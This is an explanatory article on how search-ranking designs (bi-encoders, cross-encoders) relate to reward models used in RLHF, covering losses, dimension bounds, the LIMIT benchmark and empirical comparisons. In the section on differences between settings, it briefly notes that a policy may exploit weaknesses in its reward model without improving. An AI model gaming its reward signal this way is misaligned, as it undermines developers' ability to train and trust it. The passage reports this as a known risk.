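# Cross-encoders, bi-encoders and reward models: what search ranking teaches about scoring language model outputs

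## How search engines and reward models score a pair of texts

A search engine scores each pair of a query and a document, then sorts the documents by score. Developers of chat assistants train a *reward model* to score a prompt and a response in much the same way. The score estimates how well people would like the response, and the developers use it to train the assistant. A neural network can score a pair of texts in two ways. A *bi-encoder* (also called a dual encoder) turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, without access to the other text, and then compares the two vectors. A *cross-encoder* reads both texts as one input and outputs one score. Search researchers have spent years measuring the computing resources each design needs and how well it ranks. How much of their work applies to reward models depends on how closely a newly generated response resembles a document in a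 collection.

### One query, two stages

In *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*, a survey of the search literature, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) discuss the query "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage about Sala Baker, the actor best known for playing the villain Sauron, answers it. The passage doesn't contain the words "bad guy", so a search engine that counts shared words can match it only on the film's title.

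Suppose the query goes to the search system from *Fine-Tuning LLaMA for Multi-Stage Text Retrieval* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which is built on Meta's language model LLaMA. The system searches MS MARCO, a public benchmark with 8.8 million passages from web pages. Before any query arrives, the model turns every passage into a vector of 4,096 numbers. When the query arrives, the model turns it into a vector of the same length, and the engine picks the 1,000 passages whose vectors match it best. This fast search over the whole collection is the *first stage*. If training has placed "villain" near "bad guy", the Sauron passage is among the thousand. A second model, the *reranker*, then processes the query together with each of the top 200 passages, one pair at a time, and the engine reorders those passages by the new scores. *Hypencoder Revisited* (2026) describes this arrangement as typical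 of modern search, with bi-encoders as the de facto standard for vector-based first stages and cross-encoders as the usual rerankers.

In symbols, a bi-encoder computes

s(q, d) = f(q) · g(d),

where f and g are the encoders for query and document (often the same network) and the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A cross-encoder computes

s(q, d) = h([q; d]),

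where [q; d] is the two texts joined into one sequence and h is a network that ends in a single number.

In a bi-encoder, g(d) does not depend on the query, so the search engine can compute it once per document and store it. A cross-encoder processes the query and document together, so it has to run the network again on every document for each new query. For MS MARCO, that would be 8.8 million runs per query. Search engines therefore use cross-encoders at the end of the pipeline, to score a short list of documents.

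Storing representations in advance also has a drawback. *NeoMME* (2026), a paper on encoders for text and page images, notes that the stored representation must preserve whatever evidence a later query will need. The encoder g has to compress the Sauron passage before anyone has asked about the villain, the actor or the films. Zhao and colleagues report one such failure, in which a well-known bi-encoder failed to capture the rare name in the query "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", while BM25, an old formula based on matching words, succeeded.

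### How researchers measure a ranking

*Recall@k* is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the top k results. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) is the average, over queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document. *nDCG@10* measures how well the top ten results are ordered. The result at rank i contributes (2^g − 1) / log₂(i + 1), where g is its grade of relevance, and the score is the sum over the ten results divided by the sum for a perfect ordering.

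Suppose the Sauron passage is the only relevant one, with grade 1, and the first stage ranks it third while the reranker ranks it first. Recall@10 is 1 both times, but the reciprocal rank rises from 0.33 to 1 and nDCG@10 from 0.5 to 1. Researchers judge a first stage mostly by recall, because a reranker cannot restore a passage it never receives. The first stage of Ma and colleagues, for example, reaches a recall of 99.4% at 1,000 passages. For rerankers, researchers prefer MRR and nDCG. All these metrics depend on the labels. Zhao and colleagues note that most MS MARCO queries have a single labelled passage although the collection probably holds more good ones, so the benchmark probably counts some good results as errors.

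### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Third, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to raise the scores. In this last step, the language model is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

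The preferences usually come as pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the Ramaphosa answer.

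Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the rejected one, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, puts the probability of this preference at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The *Bradley-Terry loss* is the negative logarithm of that probability:

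L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the Ramaphosa answer two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes nothing either, because both responses share the prompt. An answer about South Africa and a poem that both score 3 may therefore not be equally good. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes setting the overall level by shifting the scores before reinforcement learning so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. OpenAI's labellers also ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which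 yields 6 to 36 comparisons instead of one.

The policy's training objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues write it as the expected value of r(x, y) minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Many current methods sample a group of responses to each prompt, compare each reward with the group's average, and make the above-average responses more likely. An offset that depends only on the prompt again cancels out.

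Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

### The ordinary reward model is a cross-encoder

Best-of-N looks a good deal like retrieving and reranking. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, spell out the correspondence:

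| Search | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Document | Response |
| Collection | All responses the policy could write |
| First stage | Policy |
| Reranker | Reward model |
| Retrieve, then rerank | Best-of-N |

To support the analogy, Jin and colleagues compared a search model on factual questions with a language model on school mathematics. In both cases, the chance that at least one of N candidates is right rose with N. This is weak evidence that the two are alike, because adding candidates can never lower that chance. Jin and colleagues also liken the policy to a bi-encoder, because it picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) by a dot product between its internal state and the token's vector. This comparison holds for a single token, but the internal state already reflects the prompt and everything written so far, so the policy never encodes a whole response separately from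 its prompt. They acknowledge that token-by-token generation differs from retrieval.

The match between reranker and reward model is much closer, and extends to how they are coded. The reranker of Ma and colleagues joins query and document into one sequence with an end marker, runs the language model over it, and passes the last layer's vector for the final token through a linear layer (a weighted sum) to get one number. In the default implementation of a reward model that Lambert gives, the language model runs over the joined prompt and response, and a linear layer again turns the last layer's vector for the final token into one number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the same method and adds that developers discard the outputs at all earlier tokens. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes rerankers built on BERT, Google's language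 model of 2018, whose formula differs only in taking the vector from a special token at the start.

Rerankers and reward models are also trained with related losses. Ma and colleagues trained their reranker with a contrastive loss, which raises the score of one relevant passage against those of several irrelevant ones. With only one irrelevant passage, this loss is algebraically the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

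Older rerankers are built on models like BERT, in which every token can draw on every other, whereas most reward models are built on models like LLaMA, in which tokens can draw only on what comes before them. The prompt's computations are therefore the same whatever response follows, and software can do them once for a whole group of responses. This means a joint reward model can already get part of the saving that separate encoding would bring.

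Reward models are already cross-encoders. Switching to a bi-encoder, r(x, y) = f(x) · g(y), would let developers store each response's vector, which saves work only if that response is scored again. In exchange, the model would no longer encode the prompt and response together. For example, the answer "Jacob Zuma" is wrong for a user who asks who South Africa's president is today, but right for one who asks about 2012. A bi-encoder would use the same vector g(y) in both cases, so any difference in score would have to come from the prompt's vector f(x).

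### Three pairs that a scorer can join or separate

The pair can be a prompt and a response, or two responses to the same prompt, and a scorer can read either pair together or separately. An ordinary reward model scores each response without seeing the others. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) instead puts all N responses into one input, with separators between them, and reads off a score at the end of each, so one run of the network scores them all. Search has the same options. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Retriever-Reranker Pipelines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) lists cross-encoders that read a query with two documents at a time, and others that read it with all the candidates at once.

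The remaining pair is *the criterion and the response*, where the criterion may be a written standard or a description of the user whose preferences count. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a bi-encoder and a reranker that both accept an instruction defining what counts as relevant. The bi-encoder encodes the instruction together with the query and encodes the document alone, so one stored vector per document works for every instruction. The reranker takes the instruction, query and document as one input and scores the document by how probable "yes" is as the next word, compared with "no".

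An ordinary reward model takes no criterion as input, because training on preference data has already fixed one in its weights. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a system whose encoder reads the prompt and response jointly, but without rival responses or a stated criterion. A small network then derives scores on 19 dimensions from that encoding. Descriptions of scoring as "joint" or "separate" therefore need to specify which pair of texts they mean. A finding from search research about reading the query and document together is relevant to reading the prompt and response together, but may not be relevant to whether a reward model should compare two responses side by side.

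### Where the two settings differ

A search engine scores the same documents against many queries. MS MARCO has about half a million training queries for one fixed set of passages, and each passage vector can be reused for all of them. In RLHF, the policy writes each response to one prompt, the reward model usually scores it once, and the next round brings new responses. Developers do score the same texts repeatedly when they use benchmarks or fixed pools of candidates. *Diffusion Reward Models* handles these cases by storing a joint encoding of each prompt and response, so even this reuse does not require encoding them separately. Reuse also saves less than in search, because the reward model needs only one run per response, which takes considerably less compute than generating the response, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

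Search engines and reward models also score different kinds of candidates. Most of a search collection is irrelevant to any given query, and the first stage exists to discard it, whereas a competent policy's responses are nearly all on topic. Jin and colleagues order wrong responses by difficulty, from a random unrelated text, through an answer to a similar prompt, to a wrong answer that the policy gives to the prompt itself when sampling close to its most likely output. A reward model in use mostly scores responses at the hard end of that scale. Among search models, the reranker has the most similar task, so Ma and colleagues trained theirs on wrong passages from the top 200 results of their own first stage.

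The largest difference is that the policy changes in response to the score. Web publishers also try to rank higher, but a search engine does not rewrite their pages to raise their scores, whereas RLHF does roughly that to the policy. Liu and colleagues caution that a policy may drift from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting better, which is why the training objective penalizes drift. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and refit the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT researchers did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Their reward model therefore learned mainly from earlier models' outputs but had to score those of a policy still in training. Measuring nDCG@10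 on a fixed collection does not show how well a scorer handles such a change in the outputs it scores.

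## What two separate vectors can and cannot express

A bi-encoder compares its two vectors with a dot product, which limits the patterns of scores it can produce even if both encoders are perfect. Several papers since 2025 have worked out where the limit lies, and they disagree about how much it matters for search. The limit matters less for reward models, because developers rarely score a response under more than one prompt. A bi-encoder reward model would have a different problem, because it would have to encode the response without access to the prompt.

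### Scores as a table

The scores form a table with a row for every query and a column for every document. If each vector is a single number, uᵢ for query i and vⱼ for document j, the score in row i and column j is the product uᵢvⱼ, so every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. If one query's scores for three documents are 1, 2 and 4, another query's can be 3, 6 and 12, or −1, −2 and −4, but never 4, 2 and 3.

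A bi-encoder of dimension d adds up d such products, so its table is the sum of d tables of this simple kind. The *rank* of a table is the smallest number of simple tables that add up to it. A bi-encoder of dimension d can therefore produce only tables of rank d or lower. A cross-encoder computes each cell in a separate run over both texts, and its design does not limit the rank.

The matrix rank of a score table is the right measure of how many dimensions a bi-encoder needs only if the exact scores matter. If each of 100 prompts has its own single right response, a table with 1 for every right pair and 0 elsewhere has rank 100, so a bi-encoder needs 100 dimensions to reproduce it exactly. But to order the responses correctly, it only has to score the right response above the other 99 for each prompt, and many other tables do that, including some of lower rank.

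We can capture this weaker requirement by writing +1 for right pairs and −1 for wrong ones. The *sign-rank* of the table is the lowest rank of any table whose entries have the same signs. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the smallest dimension in which vectors can rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one is either the sign-rank or one less. They can differ by one because sign-rank fixes the cutoff between right and wrong at zero for all queries.

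### One hundred responses on a circle

Two dimensions are enough to get the ranking right for the 100 prompts. The responses can lie on a circle of radius 1, spaced 3.6° apart, and each prompt can have the same vector as its right response. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so the right response scores 1 and every other response scores less. A third coordinate can subtract 0.999 from every score, which puts the cutoff at zero. The sign-rank is 3 and would stay 3 for a million prompts.

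The neighbours of the right response score cos 3.6° = 0.998, barely less than the right response's score of 1. If a developer rounds every coordinate to two decimal places to save memory, the response at 0° has the vector (1.00, 0.00) and its neighbour at 3.6° has (1.00, 0.06), so both score exactly 1.00 for the prompt at 0°.

The *margin* is the smallest gap between a right response's score and a wrong one's, here about 0.002. On the circle, at most nine evenly spaced responses can have a margin of at least 0.2. More dimensions allow a larger margin. With 100 dimensions, each response can have its own axis, so that right responses score 1, wrong ones score 0, and the margin is 1. A useful theory must therefore specify how many dimensions a bi-encoder needs for a given margin.

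### A lower bound on the dimension

Weller and colleagues consider a collection of n documents in which every possible set of k documents is the right answer to some query. All vectors have length 1, and the margin is at least 2γ. They prove that the dimension must then satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof is a packing argument. Take two different sets of k documents, S and T. Some document i belongs only to S, and some document j only to T. The query for S scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T scores j above i by at least 2γ. Adding the two inequalities gives

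(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ.

Both v_i and v_j have length 1, so their difference v_i − v_j has length at most 2, and the two query vectors must therefore lie at least 2γ apart. This means that balls of radius γ around the query vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most (1 + 1/γ)^d balls fit. Each of the C(n, k) sets has its own ball, so C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

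For a margin of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard in practice, the minimum dimensions are:

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 16 | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

They note that web-scale search engines mostly store fewer than 1,000 dimensions per document and that the largest research models have about 4,096. Some entries on the right of the table exceed both figures.

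They also tested how close training comes to the minimum number of dimensions. They used gradient descent to adjust the vectors directly, without texts or encoders. There was one query for every pair of documents, and they trained on the test queries. For each dimension, they added documents until training no longer found a perfect solution. It first failed at 10 documents in 4 dimensions, at 99 in 18 dimensions, and at 626 in 45 dimensions. Training therefore needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents, although the theorem's minimum is 4. They fitted a cubic curve to these results and extended it to the sizes of real models, estimating that training would first fail at about 500,000 documents in 512 dimensions and 250 million in 4,096. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the 45 dimensions tested.

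### How many dimensions are enough

If ranking requires no margin, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to place any k documents above all the others, however many documents there are. This follows from a construction that Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, trace to a 1985 paper. The construction places the documents at points t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ on a line and gives document i the vector (1, tᵢ, tᵢ², …, tᵢ^(2k)). The query vector lists the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 2k, so its dot product with document i's vector is the polynomial's value at tᵢ. A polynomial of degree 2k can change sign 2k times, which is enough to make it positive at any k chosen points and negative at all the others. For k = 1 this gives 3 dimensions, as in the circle example. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based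 Top-k Retrieval*, likewise find that the required dimension grows in proportion to k and does not depend on the size of the collection.

The margin in this construction is tiny. For 46 documents and k = 2, the formula of Bangachev and colleagues guarantees only about 0.00000002. Their main theorem is about large margins. If every set of k of the n documents is the answer to some query, the best possible margin in unlimited dimensions is about 1/√k. They prove that a bi-encoder can come close to this margin with a dimension proportional to k log n. A lower bound proportional to k log(n/k) shows that the dimension cannot be much smaller.

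The proof starts from the best vectors in unlimited dimensions and compresses them. Bangachev and colleagues first show that a query vector with the required margin exists exactly when certain weighted averages of the document vectors, with the irrelevant ones reversed, are long enough. Each weighted average is well approximated by a plain average of on the order of k of these vectors, so the compression only has to preserve the lengths of the plain averages. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this is possible in a dimension that grows with the logarithm of the number of plain averages. The theorem does not specify its constant, so it gives no exact dimension for a particular collection. The required dimension grows slowly, though, since going from a million documents to a billion multiplies log n by only 1.5.

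The table above assumes a margin of 0.2, but the ceiling of 1/√k limits the margin to about 0.1 for k = 100 and about 0.03 for k = 1,000. No bi-encoder of any size can meet the assumption in those two columns. The theorem is still true there, but the large numbers are not evidence that a few thousand more dimensions would solve the problem. A margin of 0.2 is possible only up to about k = 25, and for k = 10 the table's minimum is 90 dimensions even for ten billion documents.

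Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment without texts, using up to 240 documents. The required dimension again rose with the number of documents when they used Weller and colleagues' contrastive loss, but it stayed close to the theoretical minimum of 5 when they used a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. The breaking points that Weller and colleagues extrapolated therefore depend heavily on the training loss and are poor estimates of what vectors of a given size can represent.

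### LIMIT, an easy task that bi-encoders fail

Weller and colleagues also built a search benchmark called LIMIT, based on their theory. Each of its 50,000 documents describes a person and lists things the person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries has the form "who likes X?" and has exactly two relevant documents. All the relevant documents come from a group of 46, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

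The table shows recall in percent for some of the tested models. Promptriever is a bi-encoder trained to follow instructions, and GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which stores one vector per token.

| Model | Size of representation | Recall@2, 46 documents | Recall@100, 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
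| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | one coordinate per word | 97.8 | 93.6 |

To compare this with joint reading, Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt, and it listed the right documents for every query. They present this as a result for rerankers, but they did not test an ordinary cross-encoder, which scores one query-document pair at a time. A cross-encoder would very likely succeed too, since it only has to check whether a short list contains the item the query names.

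Weller and colleagues attribute the bi-encoders' failure largely to dimension. Some of their results support this. Promptriever's recall on the small version rises from 6.1% to 54.3% as its vectors grow from 32 numbers to 4,096. But Qwen3 Embedding gains nothing between 2,048 and 4,096, and in the experiment without texts, 12 dimensions were enough for 46 documents. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that dimension alone cannot explain the failures, because by the 2k + 1 result 5 dimensions are enough for LIMIT. BM25 encodes query and document separately and scores them with a dot product, so it is a kind of bi-encoder with a very long vector. It does well because LIMIT's queries and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89% and Qwen3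 Embedding's by 39%.

Training experiments suggest that the encoders limit performance more than the size of the vectors does. Weller and colleagues trained one bi-encoder on roughly 2,000 similar queries that asked about other likes, and its recall@10 on the test queries reached at most 2.8%. When they trained it on the test queries themselves, recall@10 was above 98% even with 32 dimensions. Vectors with 32 dimensions could therefore represent the answers, but what the encoder learned from the similar queries did not generalize to new ones.

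Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured these two things separately in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They froze the document vectors from an existing model and computed each query's vector directly from the known right answers, which gives a lower bound on the best recall that the frozen vectors allow. This bound was 100% on LIMIT, even with vectors from a small 2019 model, and above 95% on most of 20 search datasets. The clearest exception was a collection of COVID-19 papers with hundreds of relevant documents per query, which fits the theory's emphasis on k. These figures favor bi-encoders because the calculation counts a query as solved however small the margin.

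Wikum and colleagues then trained encoders to produce the query vectors from the text. On LIMIT, a version of Qwen3 Embedding reached 100% recall on its training queries and 6.8% on new ones. A multi-vector model reached 99.8% on new ones. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that take reasoning to match with documents, the Qwen model averaged 98% on training queries and 25% on new ones. The multi-vector model, which is much smaller, averaged about 18% there, so its large advantage on LIMIT is probably due in large part to LIMIT's exact word matches. Multi-vector models do have a provable theoretical advantage. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking tasks in which single vectors need exponentially more space, and *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) compares how well the two designs reproduce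 numerical scores.

### Complete rankings and unlimited dimensions

So far the only requirement has been to put k relevant documents above the rest. A reward model has to order all the responses to a prompt, since methods that compare each reward with the group's average use every score. Rozonoyer, You and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Ranking*, study the extreme case in which every possible ordering of m documents is the right one for some query. They prove that a bi-encoder that ranks by distance fails if its dimension is below

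ln(m!) / (2 ln m),

which grows roughly as m/2. The proof counts orderings. As a query vector moves through d-dimensional space, the order of its distances to m fixed points can take at most m^(2d) forms, and the task requires m! of them. The formula gives at least 4 dimensions for 10 documents, 40 for 100 and 428 for 1,000. For vectors of length 1, ranking by distance and ranking by dot product are the same. About m dimensions are also enough, because if every document has its own axis, a query vector can list any scores at all.

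With one coordinate per document, as in the last construction, a bi-encoder can exactly reproduce every score in any finite table. *In Defense of Dual-Encoders for Neural Ranking* (Menon et al., 2022) extends this idea to texts outside a fixed list. With enough dimensions, a bi-encoder can approximate any continuous scoring function as closely as desired. This works because a sum of products of the form a(q) · b(d) is a dot product, and such sums can approximate any continuous function of q and d on a bounded domain.

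Results of this kind show that there is no absolute limit on what separate encoding can express, but they don't establish how many dimensions a task needs or whether training would find the right encoders. In the version with one coordinate per document, the query encoder must compute the score of every document in the collection by itself, so the construction only moves the work into the encoder. The construction also requires the list of documents in advance, and in RLHF that list doesn't exist until the policy has written its responses.

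### Most reward tables are nearly empty

All the lower bounds above rely on many queries sharing the same documents. Weller and colleagues measured this sharing by adding up, for each query, how much its set of relevant documents overlaps with those of all other queries. LIMIT averages 28.5, because each query shares one of its two documents with about 85 others. Natural Questions, a standard benchmark of questions typed into Google, scores 0, and the science benchmark SciFact scores 0.42. The highest score among the other datasets they checked was 0.59, for one whose queries come with detailed instructions about what is relevant. So the bounds describe a situation that is rare in ordinary search benchmarks. Weller and colleagues argue that benchmarks cover a tiny share of possible queries, and that users who combine conditions with "and" and "or" can make almost any set of documents the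 right answer.

Reward models are even further from that situation. Suppose a training run has 10,000 prompts and the policy writes 16 responses to each. The table has 10,000 rows, 160,000 columns and 1.6 billion cells, but training uses only 160,000 of the cells, one per column. A one-dimensional bi-encoder could fill all of these correctly by setting f(x) = 1 for every prompt and g(y) to the right reward for y under the prompt it came from. Its scores in the other cells would be meaningless, but nobody would use them.

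Some columns do have several used cells. Short answers such as "Yes" or "Jacob Zuma" can recur under many prompts, and developers may score the same response against several criteria or for several users. Even then, the vectors need few dimensions. If 16 responses must be ranked in every possible order under one criterion or another, the formula of Rozonoyer and colleagues gives a minimum of 6 dimensions, and 15 are enough. Language models used as encoders commonly produce vectors with thousands of dimensions. For the group sizes used in RLHF, the limit on what vectors can represent is therefore not a good reason to reject a bi-encoder reward model.

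### Encoding a response before knowing the request

The one-dimensional solution works only if the encoder g can infer the prompt from the response y alone. It often can, because a response such as "South Africa's president is Cyril Ramaphosa" reveals most of the question, but a bare answer such as "Jacob Zuma" does not.

The main limit on two separate vectors is how they are combined, rather than how much they can store. A response of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,768 takes up 15,000 bits, and a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536, so the vector could in principle contain the whole response word for word. But for a given prompt, f(x) is a fixed list of weights, and the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates of g(y). A weighted sum cannot decompress a text and look something up in it, so g(y) must already contain whatever the prompt makes relevant, in a form that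 a weighted sum can extract.

A user visiting a city with 100 sights may ask for a travel plan that includes exactly one of two named sights, say the castle and the cathedral. Suppose g(y) has one coordinate per sight, recording whether the plan includes it. No set of weights on these coordinates ranks the plans correctly. If adding the castle to an empty plan raises the score, and adding the cathedral does too, then a plan with both wrongly scores higher than a plan with only one. The encoder could add a coordinate for every pair of sights, recording whether the plan includes exactly one of them, but there are 4,950 pairs, so this takes more than 4,096 dimensions.

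If the scores must be exactly +1 for right plans and −1 for wrong ones, the vectors need 4,950 dimensions, because that is the rank of the table of all requests and all possible plans. If only the order matters, fewer dimensions may be enough, but a bound that Bangachev and colleagues use for such tables implies that the margin cannot exceed about 0.03, however many dimensions the vectors have. A cross-encoder avoids both limits because it reads the names of the two sights in the prompt and only has to check the plan for those two.

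The sparsity of the table of actual rewards doesn't help here. Each plan may be scored under only one request, but a plan that includes the castle and leaves out the cathedral doesn't show whether the user asked for exactly that. The encoder has to produce a vector that works for every request that could have led to the plan.

Rules of this kind can also be hard to learn. Wikum and colleagues constructed a search task from longer versions of the "exactly one" rule. Each document has a binary code, and each digit of the right document's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Changing one word, from "waterproof insulated jacket" to "lightweight waterproof jacket", can make a completely different document the right one. A small neural network can represent a perfect query encoder for the task. Yet they prove that if a learner has access only to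 averages over the training data, the number of averages it needs grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary. Under some conditions, this result covers the usual way of training neural networks on batches of examples. A learner with access to individual examples solves the same task quickly with ordinary linear algebra, and Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived. They also kept the document vectors fixed and made only the query encoder hard to learn. In a bi-encoder reward model, the difficulty would also apply to the response encoder, because the policy keeps producing new texts for it to encode.

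## How much accuracy separate encoding costs in search

Search researchers have compared cross-encoders with bi-encoders many times, but few of the comparisons are fair. The cross-encoder often starts from a different language model, learns from different examples, or scores only a short list from which another model has already removed most of the wrong documents. In the fairest comparisons, the cross-encoder usually scores higher, mostly by one to ten points out of 100. Its lead tends to be largest when the candidates are hard to tell apart, as they usually are for a reward model.

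### Two designs built on T5

*In Defense of Cross-Encoders for Zero-Shot Retrieval* (Rosa, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of cross-encoders and bi-encoders across model sizes. It tested a cross-encoder, monoT5, against two bi-encoders, GTR and SGPT. GTR and monoT5 are built on Google's language model T5, and SGPT is built on GPT-style models. All three were trained on MS MARCO. The bi-encoders searched whole collections, while monoT5 reordered the 1,000 texts that BM25 ranked highest. The paper tested the models on new MS MARCO queries and on BEIR, a set of 18 search datasets from fields such as biomedicine and finance that were not used in the MS MARCO training.

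| Model | Parameters | MS MARCO (MRR@10) | BEIR (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 18.7 | 43.2 |
| monoT5 (cross-encoder) | 60 million | 35.6 | 42.5 |
| monoT5 | 220 million | 38.1 | 47.8 |
| monoT5 | 3 billion | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| GTR (bi-encoder) | 1.24 billion | 38.5 | 45.3 |
| GTR | 4.8 billion | 38.8 | 45.8 |
| SGPT (bi-encoder) | 2.7 billion | 32.8 | 45.3 |
| SGPT | 5.8 billion | 33.5 | 49.0 |

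On MS MARCO, the largest monoT5 leads the largest GTR by only one point. On BEIR, it leads GTR by 7.4 points and SGPT by 4.2, although SGPT has almost twice as many parameters as monoT5. Size also matters more on unfamiliar subjects. Increasing monoT5 from 60 million to 3 billion parameters raises its score by 4 points on MS MARCO and 11 on BEIR.

The parameter counts in the table are a little misleading because GTR keeps only the encoder half of T5. The GTR with 1.24 billion parameters and the monoT5 with 3 billion start from T5 models of the same size. The gap between them is 1.3 points on MS MARCO and 7.9 on BEIR.

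The training data also favoured the bi-encoder. Rosa and colleagues meant to leave out models with special pretraining for search, but GTR was trained on two billion question-answer pairs from web forums before it was trained on MS MARCO. Its developers also trained a version without that first step, which scores 43.3 on BEIR at 1.24 billion parameters, about ten points below monoT5.

BM25 might have helped monoT5 by supplying good candidates. To check, Rosa and colleagues used a 335-million-parameter GTR to select the 1,000 candidates instead, on eight of the datasets. The 220-million-parameter monoT5 averaged 49.6 with either first stage, which rules out a special advantage from BM25. GTR's own ranking averages about 45.1 on those eight datasets, so reordering its candidates with a smaller cross-encoder added 4.5 points. The test doesn't show how monoT5 would do without a first stage, when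 it would have to reject millions of documents by itself.

The largest monoT5 beats the largest GTR on 16 of the 18 datasets. The exceptions are Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions, and ArguAna, where the query is an argument and the right document is a counterargument. MonoT5 trails by 16 points on ArguAna. Joint encoding lets a model compare two texts in detail, but the training data still determines which relationship between them it scores. Training on MS MARCO probably led monoT5 to favor passages that answer a question, which neither task calls for.

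*Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (Ni, Qu and colleagues, 2021) had reached a more hopeful conclusion about bi-encoders. Many researchers believed that a single dot product was too weak to work well on new subjects. The paper tested this by enlarging GTR's encoders while keeping the vectors at 768 numbers. The BEIR average rose from 41.6 at 110 million parameters to 44.5 at 335 million, 45.3 at 1.24 billion and 45.8 at 4.8 billion. Since the vectors stayed the same size, the smaller encoders must have been making poor use of them.

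Most of that gain came from the first step, and the last fourteenfold increase in model size added only 1.3 points. Rosa and colleagues suspect that GTR's fixed vector size caused the slowdown, because SGPT's vectors grow with the model and its scores kept rising. This is weak evidence, since SGPT differs from GTR in many other ways. Either way, the two papers are compatible. Larger bi-encoders generalize better than small ones, and in these tests cross-encoders of the same size generalized better still.

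### Pairs built on newer language models

The LLaMA search system of Ma and colleagues is a closer match. Its bi-encoder and reranker both start from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and both were trained on MS MARCO with 15 hard negatives (wrong passages that are difficult to tell from the right one) per query. The two models' hard negatives came from different search systems, and the bi-encoder also used other queries' passages from the same training batch as wrong answers. On MS MARCO, the bi-encoder alone reaches an MRR@10 of 41.2, and reranking its top 200 passages raises this to 44.9. On 13 BEIR datasets, reranking raises the average nDCG@10 from 55.1 to 56.6, improving the score on eight datasets and lowering it on five.

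The gap is now larger on familiar data (3.7 points) than on unfamiliar data (1.5 points), the reverse of the 2022 pattern. One likely reason is that the bi-encoder had improved considerably. The largest GTR averages 49.3 on the same 13 datasets. A reranker built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did no better on BEIR than the one with 7 billion. The large out-of-domain gap that Rosa and colleagues found is therefore not inherent to the two designs.

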